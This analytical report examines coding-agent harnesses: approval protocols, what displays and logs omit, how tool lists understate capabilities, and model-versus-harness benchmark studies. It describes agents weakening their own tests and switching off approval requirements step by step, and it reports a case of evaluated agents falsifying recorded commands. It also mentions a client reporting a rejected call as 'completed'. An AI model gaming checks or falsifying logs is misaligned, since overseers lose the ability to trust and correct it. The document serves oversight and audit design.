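The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) can carry diff updates, which Chen gave as an example of something that may not fit through MCP. In that respect the common subset is richer than Chen's argument suggests. ACP's weakness is that it requires only an identifier when an agent reports a tool call. It recommends a title and makes the tool's raw input and output optional, so an agent can report "Reading configuration file", leave out the path, and still conform. Vendors can add details in `_meta`, but ACP forbids other implementations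 to make assumptions about the values there. A client written for many agents therefore can't rely on that field, which supports Chen's point.

An agent can also omit information that the protocol lets it send, or send false information. In *ACP: permission rejection not reported to client*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported two faults in Cursor's use of ACP. When Cursor rejected a tool call internally, it sent the client the status "completed". It also never sent the permission request, so the client had nothing to show the user for approval. Cursor agreed that the status should have been "failed". ACP has messages for both the rejection and the permission request, so the protocol was not at fault, but the user of a correctly written client would still have believed that the action had gone ahead.

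### What an approval covers

In the VS Code example, the second answer approves all later commands that start with `pnpm test`. That command runs whatever script the project has defined as "test". If the agent later edits the script, the approved command will run different code. The approval covers only the command's text, so to know what the command does, the user would have to read the script each time it changes.

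According to OpenAI's documentation, a client should show the host and protocol when Codex requests network access, and should not rely on the command field as a meaningful preview. Codex also groups simultaneous requests to the same destination, so one approval can allow several of them. This spares the user repeated questions, but the user may approve a connection without knowing what the agent will send over it.

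A recorded approval doesn't prove that a person read the request. ACP allows clients to accept or reject requests automatically according to the user's settings, and in some products a trained classifier decides. An ACP reply contains the chosen option but has no standard field for who or what chose it.

Both protocols specify what happens when an approval request goes unanswered. If a client disconnects while a Codex approval is pending, the App Server sends the request again when a client resumes the thread. Nigmatullin's code change *Replay pending item requests on thread/resume* added this behavior, along with a notification that lets every connected client remove the request once it is settled. When a user cancels work, the Agent Client Protocol requires the agent to treat that work's pending requests as not approved. The agent must also not treat an unfamiliar reply as approval.

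Claude Code's recent history contains several cases in which the question or the answer did not get through, according to Anthropic's Claude Code changelog (2026):

- Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked calls that the user can approve afterwards. Since 30 October, it has refused approval if the user can't read the whole call, even if the only obstacle is a terminal window that is too short.
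- In cloud sessions, an MCP server could ask the user to fill in a form, and the session would cancel the request without showing it. Requests to open a link could go unseen in the same way. Anthropic added a visible card for forms on 31 October and one for links on 3 November.
- In cloud sessions of Cowork, another Anthropic product, a hook could replace the user's answer to a question before Claude received it. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop. Anthropic removed this ability on 9 November.

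The hook case is the most troubling of these because a person could read the question, answer it carefully and still have no control over what the model received.

Other changes reduce how often Claude Code asks users for approval. Since 6 November, users have been able to set it to deny any call that would otherwise wait for an answer. Three days later, Anthropic stopped prompts for tool calls made by mods, a kind of extension that Claude itself can write. This applies even if a user's rule requires approval for such calls, although rules that forbid a call still work. An "ask" rule in a settings file therefore does not guarantee that Claude Code will ask.

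### What the display leaves out

At any step of a run, the model's output, the action the harness executed, the log entry and the client's display can all differ. Two changes to Claude Code in early 2026 affected different parts of this chain, and users objected to both.

Earlier versions of Claude Code listed each file that Claude read, along with the number of lines. Version 2.1.20 replaced the list with a summary such as "Read 3 files", and users had to press a keyboard shortcut to see the details (Sawers, 2026, *Claude Code hid file-access data*). The model still named the files in its tool calls, the harness still read them, and the log still contained their paths.

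Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave Anthropic's reasons for the shorter display on Hacker News (as bcherny). Early versions went wrong within 30 seconds when left unattended. By February, runs often lasted minutes, hours or even days, and their output could overwhelm a terminal, which has little space and sometimes draws text slowly. Anthropic's staff had tried the shorter display for more than a month, and Cherny wrote that most users preferred it.

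The users who objected mostly wanted the file names so that they could intervene early. One, who described himself as a chief technology officer, said that files containing the word "payment" may belong to quite different parts of a large company's code. He wanted to check in the first few seconds that Claude was looking in the right place, and then turn to other work. Others asked what use the number of files was on its own. The objection seems right for users who want to intervene early, because a count can show that the agent is active but not that it has opened the wrong file.

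Anthropic responded by changing the existing "verbose mode" to show the file paths without most of the other detail. Many users didn't realize the mode had changed and kept objecting that it showed too much. Cherny conceded that Anthropic probably should have renamed the mode. A user who relied on a screen reader had a different problem, because someone listening to the output cannot skim a long list for the relevant line.

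Outside developers also restored the missing detail. One built claude-devtools, which reads the session logs on the user's computer and reconstructs the file reads, edits and tool calls in a separate window. Another wrote a patch, *show file in collapsed read*, that puts the file names back into the summary line. According to its description, Claude Code already extracted the paths and displayed them while the agent was working, but discarded them when it collapsed the line. Cursor users reported similar behavior in *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*. One saw the file name appear while Cursor was reading, then vanish, leaving only the word "Read". Cursor's staff suspected a connected MCP server that made many tool calls, so that case may have been a fault rather than a design decision.

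In the second change, Claude Code began sending requests with a setting that hides the model's thinking (the text it produces before it answers or acts) from the display. Cherny explained in April that most people didn't look at this text, and that leaving out its summaries made responses faster. He stressed that Claude still thought as before, and that users could turn the summaries back on with `showThinkingSummaries: true`.

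This time the local log changed too. Cherny was replying to a user who had analysed stored transcripts and concluded that Claude was thinking less. He pointed out that transcripts recorded under the new setting contain no raw thinking, which had probably influenced the analysis. He also acknowledged that Claude's thinking had been affected by two separate changes, one to how the model decides when to stop and one to the default level of effort. With no thinking in the transcripts, the user could not tell whether the model was thinking less or the log was leaving its thinking out. A tool like claude-devtools can't help, because it can display only what the log contains.

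Some users had relied on this text to stop Claude when it started on the wrong approach, or to notice an instruction they had left out of their request. The complaints continued into May, when developers at workshops in London raised the missing text with Anthropic, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report.

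A harness can also remove thinking from the model's own context. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) describes one such case, based on Anthropic's account. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear old thinking once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The forgetfulness that users saw came from the input that the harness built for the model.

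Codex's protocol has a similar gap. When Codex compacts a conversation, it sends the client a `contextCompaction` item that contains only an identifier, according to OpenAI's documentation. The client can therefore tell the user that compaction happened, but it cannot show from that item what the model no longer has in its context. Clients can also turn off individual types of notification for their own connection, so two people watching the same thread may see different amounts of detail. The option applies only to notifications, so clients cannot use it to turn off approval requests.

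## Does the list of tools show what an agent can do?

An approval prompt covers a single action that the agent has already proposed. The list of tools is available before the first model call, and a buyer can ask a vendor for it. In a simple harness that acts only by executing calls to listed tools, the agent can do only what those tools make possible, alone or in combination, at any step.

Some agents use this limit deliberately. According to Rombaut, AutoCodeRover gives the model eight tools while it looks for the source of a bug, and all of them only search or read. A model that misjudges the bug at this stage, or follows an instruction planted in a code comment, cannot damage the code. Prometheus has 17 tools but offers the model only 1 to 12 of them at each step of its workflow. The editing step has five file tools, the step that writes a test to reproduce the bug can only read files,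 and the step that checks the fix can only run commands.

However, these short lists are easy to misread. AutoCodeRover's model can write its patch in a later stage without any tools, because the patch is part of its text output. In Prometheus, the step with one tool may be able to do more than the step with five, since a command can edit or delete files or start other programs unless something outside the tool list prevents it.

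### From no tools to 37

The number of tools in the 13 agents Rombaut studied ranges from 0 in Aider to 37 in Moatless Tools. Because this number depends on how finely the developers divided the work, Rombaut also grouped the tools by what they do. Every agent whose model chooses the next step can read, search, edit and execute. Moatless Tools has at least six tools for searching, including separate ones for finding classes and functions. mini-swe-agent's only tool is a shell, which covers all four categories because the model can read a file with one command and change it with another.

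An agent can act without tools. In Aider, for example, the harness applies the edits in the model's text and runs the tests. Some listed tools do nothing to the environment, such as the `think` tool in OpenHands, which only records reasoning. The number of tools can also vary with an agent's settings. SWE-agent has 3 tools by default and 35 across its 15 optional bundles.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes a disclosure form for benchmark entries that addresses part of this problem. Developers would have to list the tools, state how the harness selects them, and say which are visible to the model and which are hidden middleware, code that acts without appearing in the model's list. Aider's developers, for example, would have to disclose its edit parser and automatic test runs.

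### What two lists rule out

Suppose agent A has six narrow tools: `list_files`, `read_file`, `search_text`, `replace_text`, `create_file` and `run_tests`. The five file tools work only inside the project folder, and `run_tests` takes no arguments and starts the project's test suite. Agent B has only a `shell` tool. Judging by the names, A cannot delete a file, read anything outside the project or contact the internet, while B might do all three.

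But tests are programs. Agent A can use `create_file` to write a test that deletes a folder, then run it with `run_tests`. Each call is ordinary for a coding agent, but together they let A run any code it writes.

This can be stated more exactly. Let $X_i$ be the set of arguments that tool $i$ accepts, and let $f_i(s, x)$ be the state of the environment after a call with argument $x$ in state $s$. If nothing else changes the environment, the states that the agent can reach from $s_0$ form the smallest set $R$ that contains $s_0$ and satisfies

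$$s \in R,\; x \in X_i \;\Rightarrow\; f_i(s, x) \in R \quad \text{for every listed tool } i.$$

The list of tools rules out only states outside $R$. To find $R$, a reader has to consider sequences of calls, because one tool can change what another does. In agent A, `create_file` changes the program that `run_tests` starts. In agent B, the argument $x$ can be any program, so $R$ is roughly as large as the sandbox and available credentials allow.

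| Outcome | Agent A, judging by tool names | Agent A, combining its tools | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a line in a project file | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Deleting a project folder | Ruled out | Possible, if tests can write to the project | Possible, if the shell can write to the project |
| Reading a private key in the user's home folder | Ruled out | Possible, if tests can read that folder | Possible, if the shell can read that folder |
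| Sending a project file to a stranger | Ruled out | Possible, if tests have network access | Possible, if the shell has network access |

Without `run_tests`, A's list would be much more informative, because A could only read and write text inside the project folder, assuming the five file tools work correctly. A also couldn't check its own repairs, and its code could still do harm later, when someone else ran the project. Most coding agents need to run code, so readers can usually learn more about what an agent can do from the limits on the processes it starts than from the names of its tools.

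Narrow tools still make some oversight easier. A permission rule can require approval for every `create_file` call in the test folder, whereas the same rule for a shell would have to recognize every command that can create a file. Edits are also easier to find in A's trace, as long as A makes them with its editing tools.

### Control of a whole desktop

Like a shell, tools for controlling a desktop are general-purpose. Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of professional tasks from 55 fields, and many of the tasks require both commands and graphical programs. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code work mainly through commands, so the benchmark adds 14 tools for desktop actions to each agent's list. These tools let the model look at screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard.

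By combining these 14 entries, an agent can in principle operate any program with a window on that desktop. A reader would need to know which programs are installed and which accounts are logged in to work out what the agent can do. If a mail program is open, for example, the agent can send email even though its list contains no email tool. The benchmark limits the agent through the virtual machine, where the input folder is read-only, the agent may write only to an output folder, and the reference answers are hidden from it.

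The results also show that agents may not use the tools they have. Graphical software is the designated main tool in 34% of the public tasks, but in most configurations desktop actions made up only a small share of the tool calls because the agents used shell commands instead. Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of the failures in one configuration of Claude Code to misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. The agent often improvised a script when the task called for specialist software.

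For a security reviewer, "can do" means anything the agent could bring about, which is very broad when the tools are general. A buyer is more likely to mean work the agent can complete, and the tool list can greatly overstate that. When models ran in the same harness with the same desktop tools, the share of tasks they solved completely ranged from 4.3% for Grok 4.3 to 21.1% for GPT-5.5. The tool list cannot explain the gap between these two models, both of which are older than the current leading ones.

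### Lists that change during a run

Six of Rombaut's 13 agents fix their tools at the start. SWE-agent can load different bundles for different attempts at the same task. Codex rebuilds its list before every model call, so a server the user connects partway through can add tools to the next request. Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, can run an external program that returns tool descriptions, so the agent's own source code doesn't determine the full list.

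Codex also has tools for finding other tools. The model can search the registered app tools with `tool_search`, and `tool_suggest` recommends some for the current task. A list taken from the first request may therefore omit a tool that the model uses later. Anyone reconstructing the run would need the list from each request.

Even that may not be enough, because what a tool can do may change while its description stays the same. Codex has a `request_permissions` tool that lets the model ask for wider sandbox access during a session. Suppose agent B has a similar tool and starts without network access. At step 12 it asks for access to download a software package, and the user agrees. The agent can now also upload files through `shell`, but the description of `shell` is the same at steps 11 and 13, so comparing the tool lists from those steps would show no difference.

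### Six ways to present the same capabilities

Two agents with the same capabilities can also behave differently because their tools present those capabilities differently. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, an experimental study from August, compared six setups for coding agents:

| Setup | What the model can use |
|---|---|
| BashOnly | A shell |
| Atomic | A shell, plus tools to search, view part of a file, replace text and create a file |
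| NLSearch | A shell, plus a search tool that accepts questions in ordinary language |
| Python | Blocks of Python code in place of tool calls |
| HypoTrack | A shell, plus a tool for recording hypotheses and confidence levels |
| Scratchpad | A shell, plus a tool for free-form notes |

The researchers tried to keep the underlying capabilities equal. Each Atomic tool does something that ordinary shell commands can do. The NLSearch tool passes the question to a second instance of the same model, which searches with shell commands and no precomputed index. In a manual check of 100 actions from the Python setup, 97 had shell counterparts and the other three were too badly formed to interpret.

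Three models (Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) attempted 65 software-repair tasks ten times in each of the six setups, for $6 \times 3 \times 65 \times 10 = 11{,}700$ runs. Each model's share of successful repairs was similar in all six setups, but the agents worked differently from one setup to another.

Xu and colleagues measured exploration by comparing the files that an agent read in repeated attempts at the same task. If two attempts read the sets of files $A$ and $B$, their distance is

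$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have no file in common. Only NLSearch increased the average distance for all three models, by 18.6% for Qwen3Coder and 21.3% for Kimi. The likely reason is that the models tended to repeat similar search patterns in the shell but phrased their questions in more varied ways. On tasks that required a new feature, the increase was only 2.7% for Qwen3Coder and 0.6% for Kimi, so the effect depends on the work.

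The wider search also found more of the relevant files, along with more irrelevant ones. With NLSearch, Sonnet read 64.3% of the files classed as relevant, compared with 57.8% in BashOnly, but the relevant share of its reading fell from 91.9% to 81.6%. A file counted as relevant if at least three successful runs in every setup had read it. The researchers checked this definition against human judgments of 619 file accesses and reported 94.4% precision and 97.6% recall. This support is weaker than it appears, because the human judges considered 575 of the accesses helpful, so calling every file relevant would have given 92.9% precision and 100% recall. The evidence that agents read different files is therefore stronger than the evidence about how useful those files were. The final patches also differed much less between setups than the reading did.

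Atomic improved consistency for all three models. The study's measure is the probability that $k$ attempts, drawn from the $n$ attempts at a task, all succeeded. If $c$ of the $n$ succeeded, this is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

For $k = 9$ and $n = 10$, a task scores 1 if every attempt succeeded, 0.1 if nine did, and 0 otherwise. Qwen3Coder's average rose from 0.020 to 0.094, the 4.7-fold improvement reported in the paper's abstract. This is roughly equivalent to going from one completely reliable task to six, out of 65. When the researchers ran 30 attempts per task, the average still rose from 0.027 to 0.087. The gains for Kimi and Sonnet were 0.014 and 0.031.

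Atomic probably helped Qwen3Coder by preventing small mistakes. Malformed commands fell from 0.96 per run to 0.01, and edits that broke the program fell from 1.64 to 0.19. Kimi and Sonnet rarely made these mistakes in the shell, so they had less to gain. The benefit may be even smaller for current models, which are much stronger than the three in the study.

The setups also differed in how many steps and tokens they used. Sonnet averaged 80 steps per run in BashOnly and 55 in Python, partly because one block of code can combine several operations. In Atomic, Sonnet needed several calls for work that had fitted into one shell command, which increased its input tokens by 20%. HypoTrack and Scratchpad made little difference, because the models mostly used them to write down reasoning they would have produced anyway.

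BashOnly and Atomic therefore allow the same actions, but BashOnly lists one tool and Atomic lists five, and the same model works differently with each. The full tool schemas would help an outsider predict some of the differences, such as fewer malformed commands, but the researchers had to run the agents to see the opposite effects on Qwen3Coder's and Sonnet's costs.

### A record of the whole configuration

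To know what an agent could do at a given moment, an outsider needs its tool schemas and the sandbox and permission settings in force at the time. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record that contains all of these, with a field for each of their eight components. The table shows what the record would store for agent B if the user granted network access at step 12.

| Moment | What the record stores | Entry for agent B |
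|---|---|---|
| Release | Harness name and version, model, each component's settings, and which parts may change and on whose authority | A shell and a permission-request tool; no network; the user may grant access |
| Run start | A copy or hash of the settings as they apply to this run | The release settings, plus the user's project instructions |
| Each material change | Old and new values, who requested and authorized the change, how long it applied, and any reversal | Network off, then on from step 12 to the end; requested by the agent, approved by the user |
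| Run end | The final settings, the outcome and the files kept as evidence | Network on; all tests passed |

A change is material if it alters the model, any component's configuration, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. Ordinary tool calls don't count, so a record of material changes would be much shorter than a trace. It would list the tools enabled in a run and their schema versions, because a product's compatibility with MCP doesn't show which actions were available in that run.

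Gertler and colleagues filled in an example for Claude Code from public documentation. They found that Claude Code does not itself produce the run-start, material-change or run-end records. Its session logs and permission events allow only a partial reconstruction of the changes.

The main reason to record changes together is that a series of them can be more serious than any one alone. In an example that Gertler and colleagues call progressive envelope degradation, an agent first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally turns off the approval requirement for that tool. Someone who reviewed each change separately might accept them all, on the grounds that the test was too strict, the tool had to save its results, and the approval prompts were slowing down the work. By the end, the agent has more authority, a person no longer approves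 its use of the tool, and the test that should catch bad results is weaker. The tool list would show at most the new tool, but comparing the settings at the start and the end would reveal the combined effect.

Gertler and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can turn off an approval could also leave that change out of the record. They recommend writing changes to append-only storage that the agent cannot reach, but this protects only the entries that arrive there. It cannot prove that the record is complete or that the recorded actions match those the harness executed. A separate observer would have to compare the recorded settings with those in force, and any parts that nobody could observe would have to be marked in the record.

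In a reported case from July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI shared techniques for making recorded commands differ from the executed ones. Investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

Vendors also have a commercial reason to resist, because a detailed record can reveal how they built their harness. The proposal lets them keep source code and private prompts out of the public version, as long as authorized auditors can inspect the material behind any hashes. Gertler and colleagues think pressure to adopt it is most likely to come from benchmark leaderboards and large buyers.

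*Rollout Cards* (2026) describes a parallel format for preserving evaluation runs, with software that checks content hashes, sequence numbers and whether event streams are append-only. These checks can detect damaged or inconsistent records but may miss an event that nobody recorded.

### HarnessCard and the EU AI Act

*Harness Engineering for Language Agents* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler form of disclosure called the HarnessCard, a one-time description to accompany a published result. Its eight required fields are the base model, control artifacts such as instructions and tests, runtime policy, action substrate, execution topology, feedback, governance and observability, and the evaluation protocol.

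The "action substrate" field covers tools, interface schemas and MCP, and specifically includes code execution and access to browsers or graphical interfaces. A reader could see at once that an agent has a shell or desktop control, even if its tool list contains dozens of narrow entries. But a card describing the published setup would not show that agent B gained network access at step 12. Gertler and colleagues also object that HarnessCard puts permissions and sandboxing under one governance heading, although the two can fail separately.

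He and colleagues examined 63 publications to see which parts of a harness they emphasized. Of 38 papers and benchmarks, 13 emphasized interfaces and 5 emphasized governance, which includes permissions. Of 25 engineering notes, protocols and technical articles, 7 emphasized interfaces and 9 emphasized governance. The sample was not meant to represent the whole field, but it suggests that people who read only the research papers may learn about an agent's tools and miss the rules that limit them. He and colleagues describe HarnessCard as a proposal and have not yet tested which fields are sufficient or too burdensome. It would let vendors describe a private harness in general terms if they state what they have withheld.

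The law also requires some disclosure. The EU AI Act obliges providers to document the systems it classes as high-risk. According to SpringLex's *Article 11 Technical documentation* (2024), which reproduces the law's text, this documentation must exist before a system goes on the market and be kept up to date. It is meant to help national authorities and conformity assessors check compliance, so customers might never see it.

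The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation, including the system's architecture, its possible interactions with outside software, human oversight and cybersecurity measures, changes planned in advance, and relevant changes the provider makes over the system's lifetime. Thorough documentation would describe much of a harness, but no item specifically requires a list of enabled tools or a copy of the settings at the start of each run. The one item that mentions third-party tools refers to those the provider used to develop the system.

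These duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing federation. Stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education and credit assessment. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall into this category, but one that repairs auth.ts probably would not.

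Suppose an employer buys such a ranking agent and later connects an MCP server that supplies applicants' social media posts. The provider would have to document how the agent can interact with outside software, but that documentation would not necessarily show whether this server was connected when the agent ranked a particular person. Article 12 of the Act also requires automatic event logs, which might show this. But Gertler and colleagues point out that the Act has no common format for recording a harness that changes independently of its model.

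## Can a capability be credited to the model or to the harness?

A complete record of a run shows which model and harness were used, but not how much each contributed to the result. Benchmark tables often name only the model, so readers may take a score as a measure of the model alone. Researchers find out how much a score depends on each by running several models in several harnesses and comparing all the combinations.

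### Four sources of variation

Wang and colleagues write the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ as a sum of five terms:

$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

The index $\sigma$ is the seed, a number that sets the random choices in a run. The average of all the scores is $\mu$. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is the model's average score across all harnesses minus $\mu$, and the harness effect $\beta_h$ is the harness's average score across all models minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the average score of a model-harness pair minus the sum of $\mu$, $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_h$. The run-to-run noise $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the score of one run minus its pair's average.

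Squaring each effect and adding up the squares over all models, harnesses and seeds gives four sums. If every model runs in every harness equally often, these sums add up exactly to the total variation in the scores:

$$SS_T = SS_M + SS_H + SS_{MH} + SS_E$$

Each source's share is its sum divided by $SS_T$. An invented example has two models and two harnesses. For simplicity, repeated runs always give the same score, so there is no noise.

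| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The models have the same average score, so both model effects are zero. The harness effects are +0.05 for X and −0.05 for Y. If only these effects mattered, both models would score 0.55 in X, but A scores 0.05 more and B 0.05 less. In Y, A scores 0.05 less than expected and B 0.05 more. All four cells therefore have a harness effect and an interaction of size 0.05, and each source contributes $4 \times 0.05^2 = 0.01$ to a total of 0.02. Half the variation is due to the harness, half to the interaction between model and harness, and none to the model.

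A test run only in X would still find A ahead by 0.10, and one run only in Y would find B ahead by the same amount. The model share is zero because these differences cancel out across the two harnesses, not because the choice of model makes no difference.

### MedicalHarness: 25 pairs on 107 tasks

Wang and colleagues applied this method to medical work. They ran five models with downloadable weights, the largest with 120 billion parameters, in five harnesses: OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw, Codex and Claude Code. Each of the 25 pairs attempted 107 tasks with three seeds, which makes $5 \times 5 \times 3 \times 107 = 8{,}025$ episodes, or runs of a task. The tasks form four groups:

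- *MedTool* (32 tasks): choose the right clinical calculators, find their inputs in a patient's record and compute the results.
- *MedMemory* (23 tasks): answer a question about a detail from 70 to 100 past consultations, which are too long for one context window.
- *MedPlanning* (28 tasks): process clinical data in many steps, for example to find every trial that a patient could join.
- *MedWeb* (24 tasks): handle hospital administration in a browser, such as an insurer's refusal to pay.

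The same local software served all the models, and every episode had a one-hour limit. The harnesses mostly kept their default settings, but the researchers raised ZeroClaw's limit on tool calls because the harness otherwise dropped its tool list after about 11 rounds.

The table gives each source's share of the variation in scores.

| Task group | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run-to-run noise |
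|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedTool | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| MedMemory | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| MedPlanning | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| MedWeb | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

The harness and its interaction with the model account for about a quarter of the variation, and almost half of that comes from the interaction. On MedPlanning, noise was the largest source of variation. Even the best model-harness pair solved only about one task in ten, so a few lucky runs could change the ranking.

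These shares depend on which models took part. One of the five, Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B, scored close to zero on MedPlanning and MedWeb in every harness, and including a very weak model makes the choice of model look more important. On MedMemory, Wang and colleagues found that the variance across harnesses for a fixed model was 0.64 times the variance across models for a fixed harness when they included all five models. With only the three models in their main comparison, and the same harnesses and tasks, the ratio was 1.45.

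No harness was best for every model. On MedTool, Hermes led with three models, while Claude Code led with GPT-OSS-120B and Codex led with Nemotron. Most leads were also too small to trust. Of 20 comparisons between the best harness and the runner-up, one for each model and task group, only two had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Both were leads for Claude Code with GPT-OSS-120B, on MedMemory and MedWeb.

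On MedTool and MedMemory, the harnesses differed mainly in how often the agent delivered an answer. For a given model, the share of episodes with an answer varied by up to 0.54 between harnesses. On questions that the model answered in every harness, scores usually varied by only 0.02 to 0.06. A hospital comparing total scores might therefore mistake a higher completion rate for better medical ability.

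The grading rules also matter. In about one in six answers, the agent put the result in its final message but not in the requested file. Wang and colleagues gave credit for these answers, but grading only the files would have changed the harness rankings.

### Switching off one mechanism at a time

Comparing whole products cannot show which mechanism caused a difference, so Wang and colleagues built MH-Lab, a small harness with a single loop and three mechanisms that can each be switched on or off. They ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B in it on the same 107 tasks. The table gives each model's score with all three mechanisms on, then the change in score when one was off.

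| Model and setting | MedTool | MedMemory | MedPlanning | MedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, everything on | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Context management off | +0.01 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.39 |
| Planning off | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Direct tool exposure off | 0.00 | −0.14 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS, everything on | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Context management off | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.17 |
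| Planning off | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.18 |
| Direct tool exposure off | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

*Context management* here means compaction. Without it, the history exceeded the input limit in 67 of 72 MedWeb episodes for Qwen3.6 and 48 of 65 for GPT-OSS. The effect is large partly because Wang and colleagues set the limit at 65,536 tokens to make compaction necessary. The five products had larger windows, and compaction occurred in only 2–5% of their episodes, so it explains little of the difference between them.

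*Planning* consists of a tool for updating a plan and a copy of the plan in every context. Without it, GPT-OSS stopped much sooner on MedWeb, with its median episode falling from 176.5 turns to 63, and its score dropped almost to zero. Qwen3.6 scored the same on MedWeb with or without planning. On MedTool, its score hardly changed without planning, but the number of episodes missing the required output rose from 24 to 47 out of 96.

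With *direct tool exposure* off, models had to search for a tool and then call it through a generic `tool_call` function. They often found the right tool but called it by its own name, which the harness rejected. Qwen3.6 did this in 95 of 96 MedTool episodes. It recovered well enough to get the same score, but used three times as many tokens.

These experiments are better evidence about causes than product comparisons, because they change only one thing. A mechanism's value still depends on the model and the task. On MedWeb, the planning tool raised GPT-OSS's score by 0.18 but did not improve Qwen3.6's.

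### The case for large harness effects

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper from May 2026, argues that the harness often matters more than the model when tasks are long and the models being compared have similar ability. Its evidence includes published scores for the same model in different harnesses, mostly on software-repair benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Change of harness | Change in score |
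|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | SEAL, a standard harness, to Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | SWE-agent to the harness of xAI, Grok's developer | 58.6% to 72–75% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HAL Generalist, a general-purpose harness, to SWE-agent | 34% to 68% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 | HAL Generalist to SWE-agent | 12% to 46% |
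| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | Before and after automatic improvement of the harness | 69.7% to 77.0% |

These gaps are too large to ignore, but striking cases cannot show how large a typical gap is. Some of the figures also come from companies that sell the better-scoring harness or an add-on to it. The two largest gaps come from comparing a general-purpose harness with one built for repairing software, so their size is unsurprising.

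The position paper also reports a controlled experiment in which three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each, in three harnesses. The minimal harness had no context compaction, retries or checks. The improved harness compacted the context and retried failed tool calls. The full harness added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state.

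| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance across models. The formula from MedicalHarness, applied to these nine averages, attributes about 88% of the variation to the harness, 3% to the model and 9% to the interaction between them. All three shares include noise.

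The choice of models and harnesses largely explains the contrast with MedicalHarness. The researchers picked three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard, then ran them in harnesses that ranged from deliberately bare to full-featured. Models with such similar scores can't produce much variation. The position paper limits its thesis to comparable models, and it concedes that similar leaderboard scores are only an informal test of comparability and depend on the harness. With that restriction, the thesis is plausible but narrower than it first appears, because it excludes the cases in which the model would matter most.

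Two models swapped order in six of the nine possible comparisons between harnesses. Three of those six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one successful attempt out of 200. The evidence that full harnesses beat bare ones is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they change the order of the models.

A similar problem affects a widely cited sixfold gap. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 features for the iPhone app of the social network Xiaohongshu. Claude Opus 4.5 completed six of the 50 tasks (12%) in Cursor and one (2%) in OpenCode, an open-source harness. If the harness made no difference, the chance of a gap at least this large would be about 11%, according to Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of attempts as independent.

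The small number of tasks is probably a bigger source of uncertainty than noise between runs. Repeated runs of Opus in Claude Code and Codex varied by at most one task, but a different set of 50 tasks might have produced a different gap. Another limitation is that the tests check only the text of the code changes and never build or run the app.

The study also shows an apparent interaction between model and harness, but it disappears on a more lenient measure. Tian and colleagues counted a task as complete only if every test passed. By that standard, GPT-5.1 did best in the harness where Opus did worst, completing three tasks in OpenCode, one in Cursor and none in Codex. But it passed 19.6% of the individual tests in Cursor and only 7.1% in OpenCode.

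### Studies that find small effects, or mostly noise

For *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o on τ-bench in September. In this benchmark, an agent deals with a simulated user and the grader checks the final state of a database. Switching between the benchmark's four built-in harnesses changed a model's score by up to 0.267 and changed the models' ranking. Each model-harness pair attempted only 15 tasks, once each, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. The researchers report that the noise in single attempts was about as large as the harness effect, and that none of their significance tests found a reliable difference.

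Other studies find that changing the harness makes little difference to accuracy:

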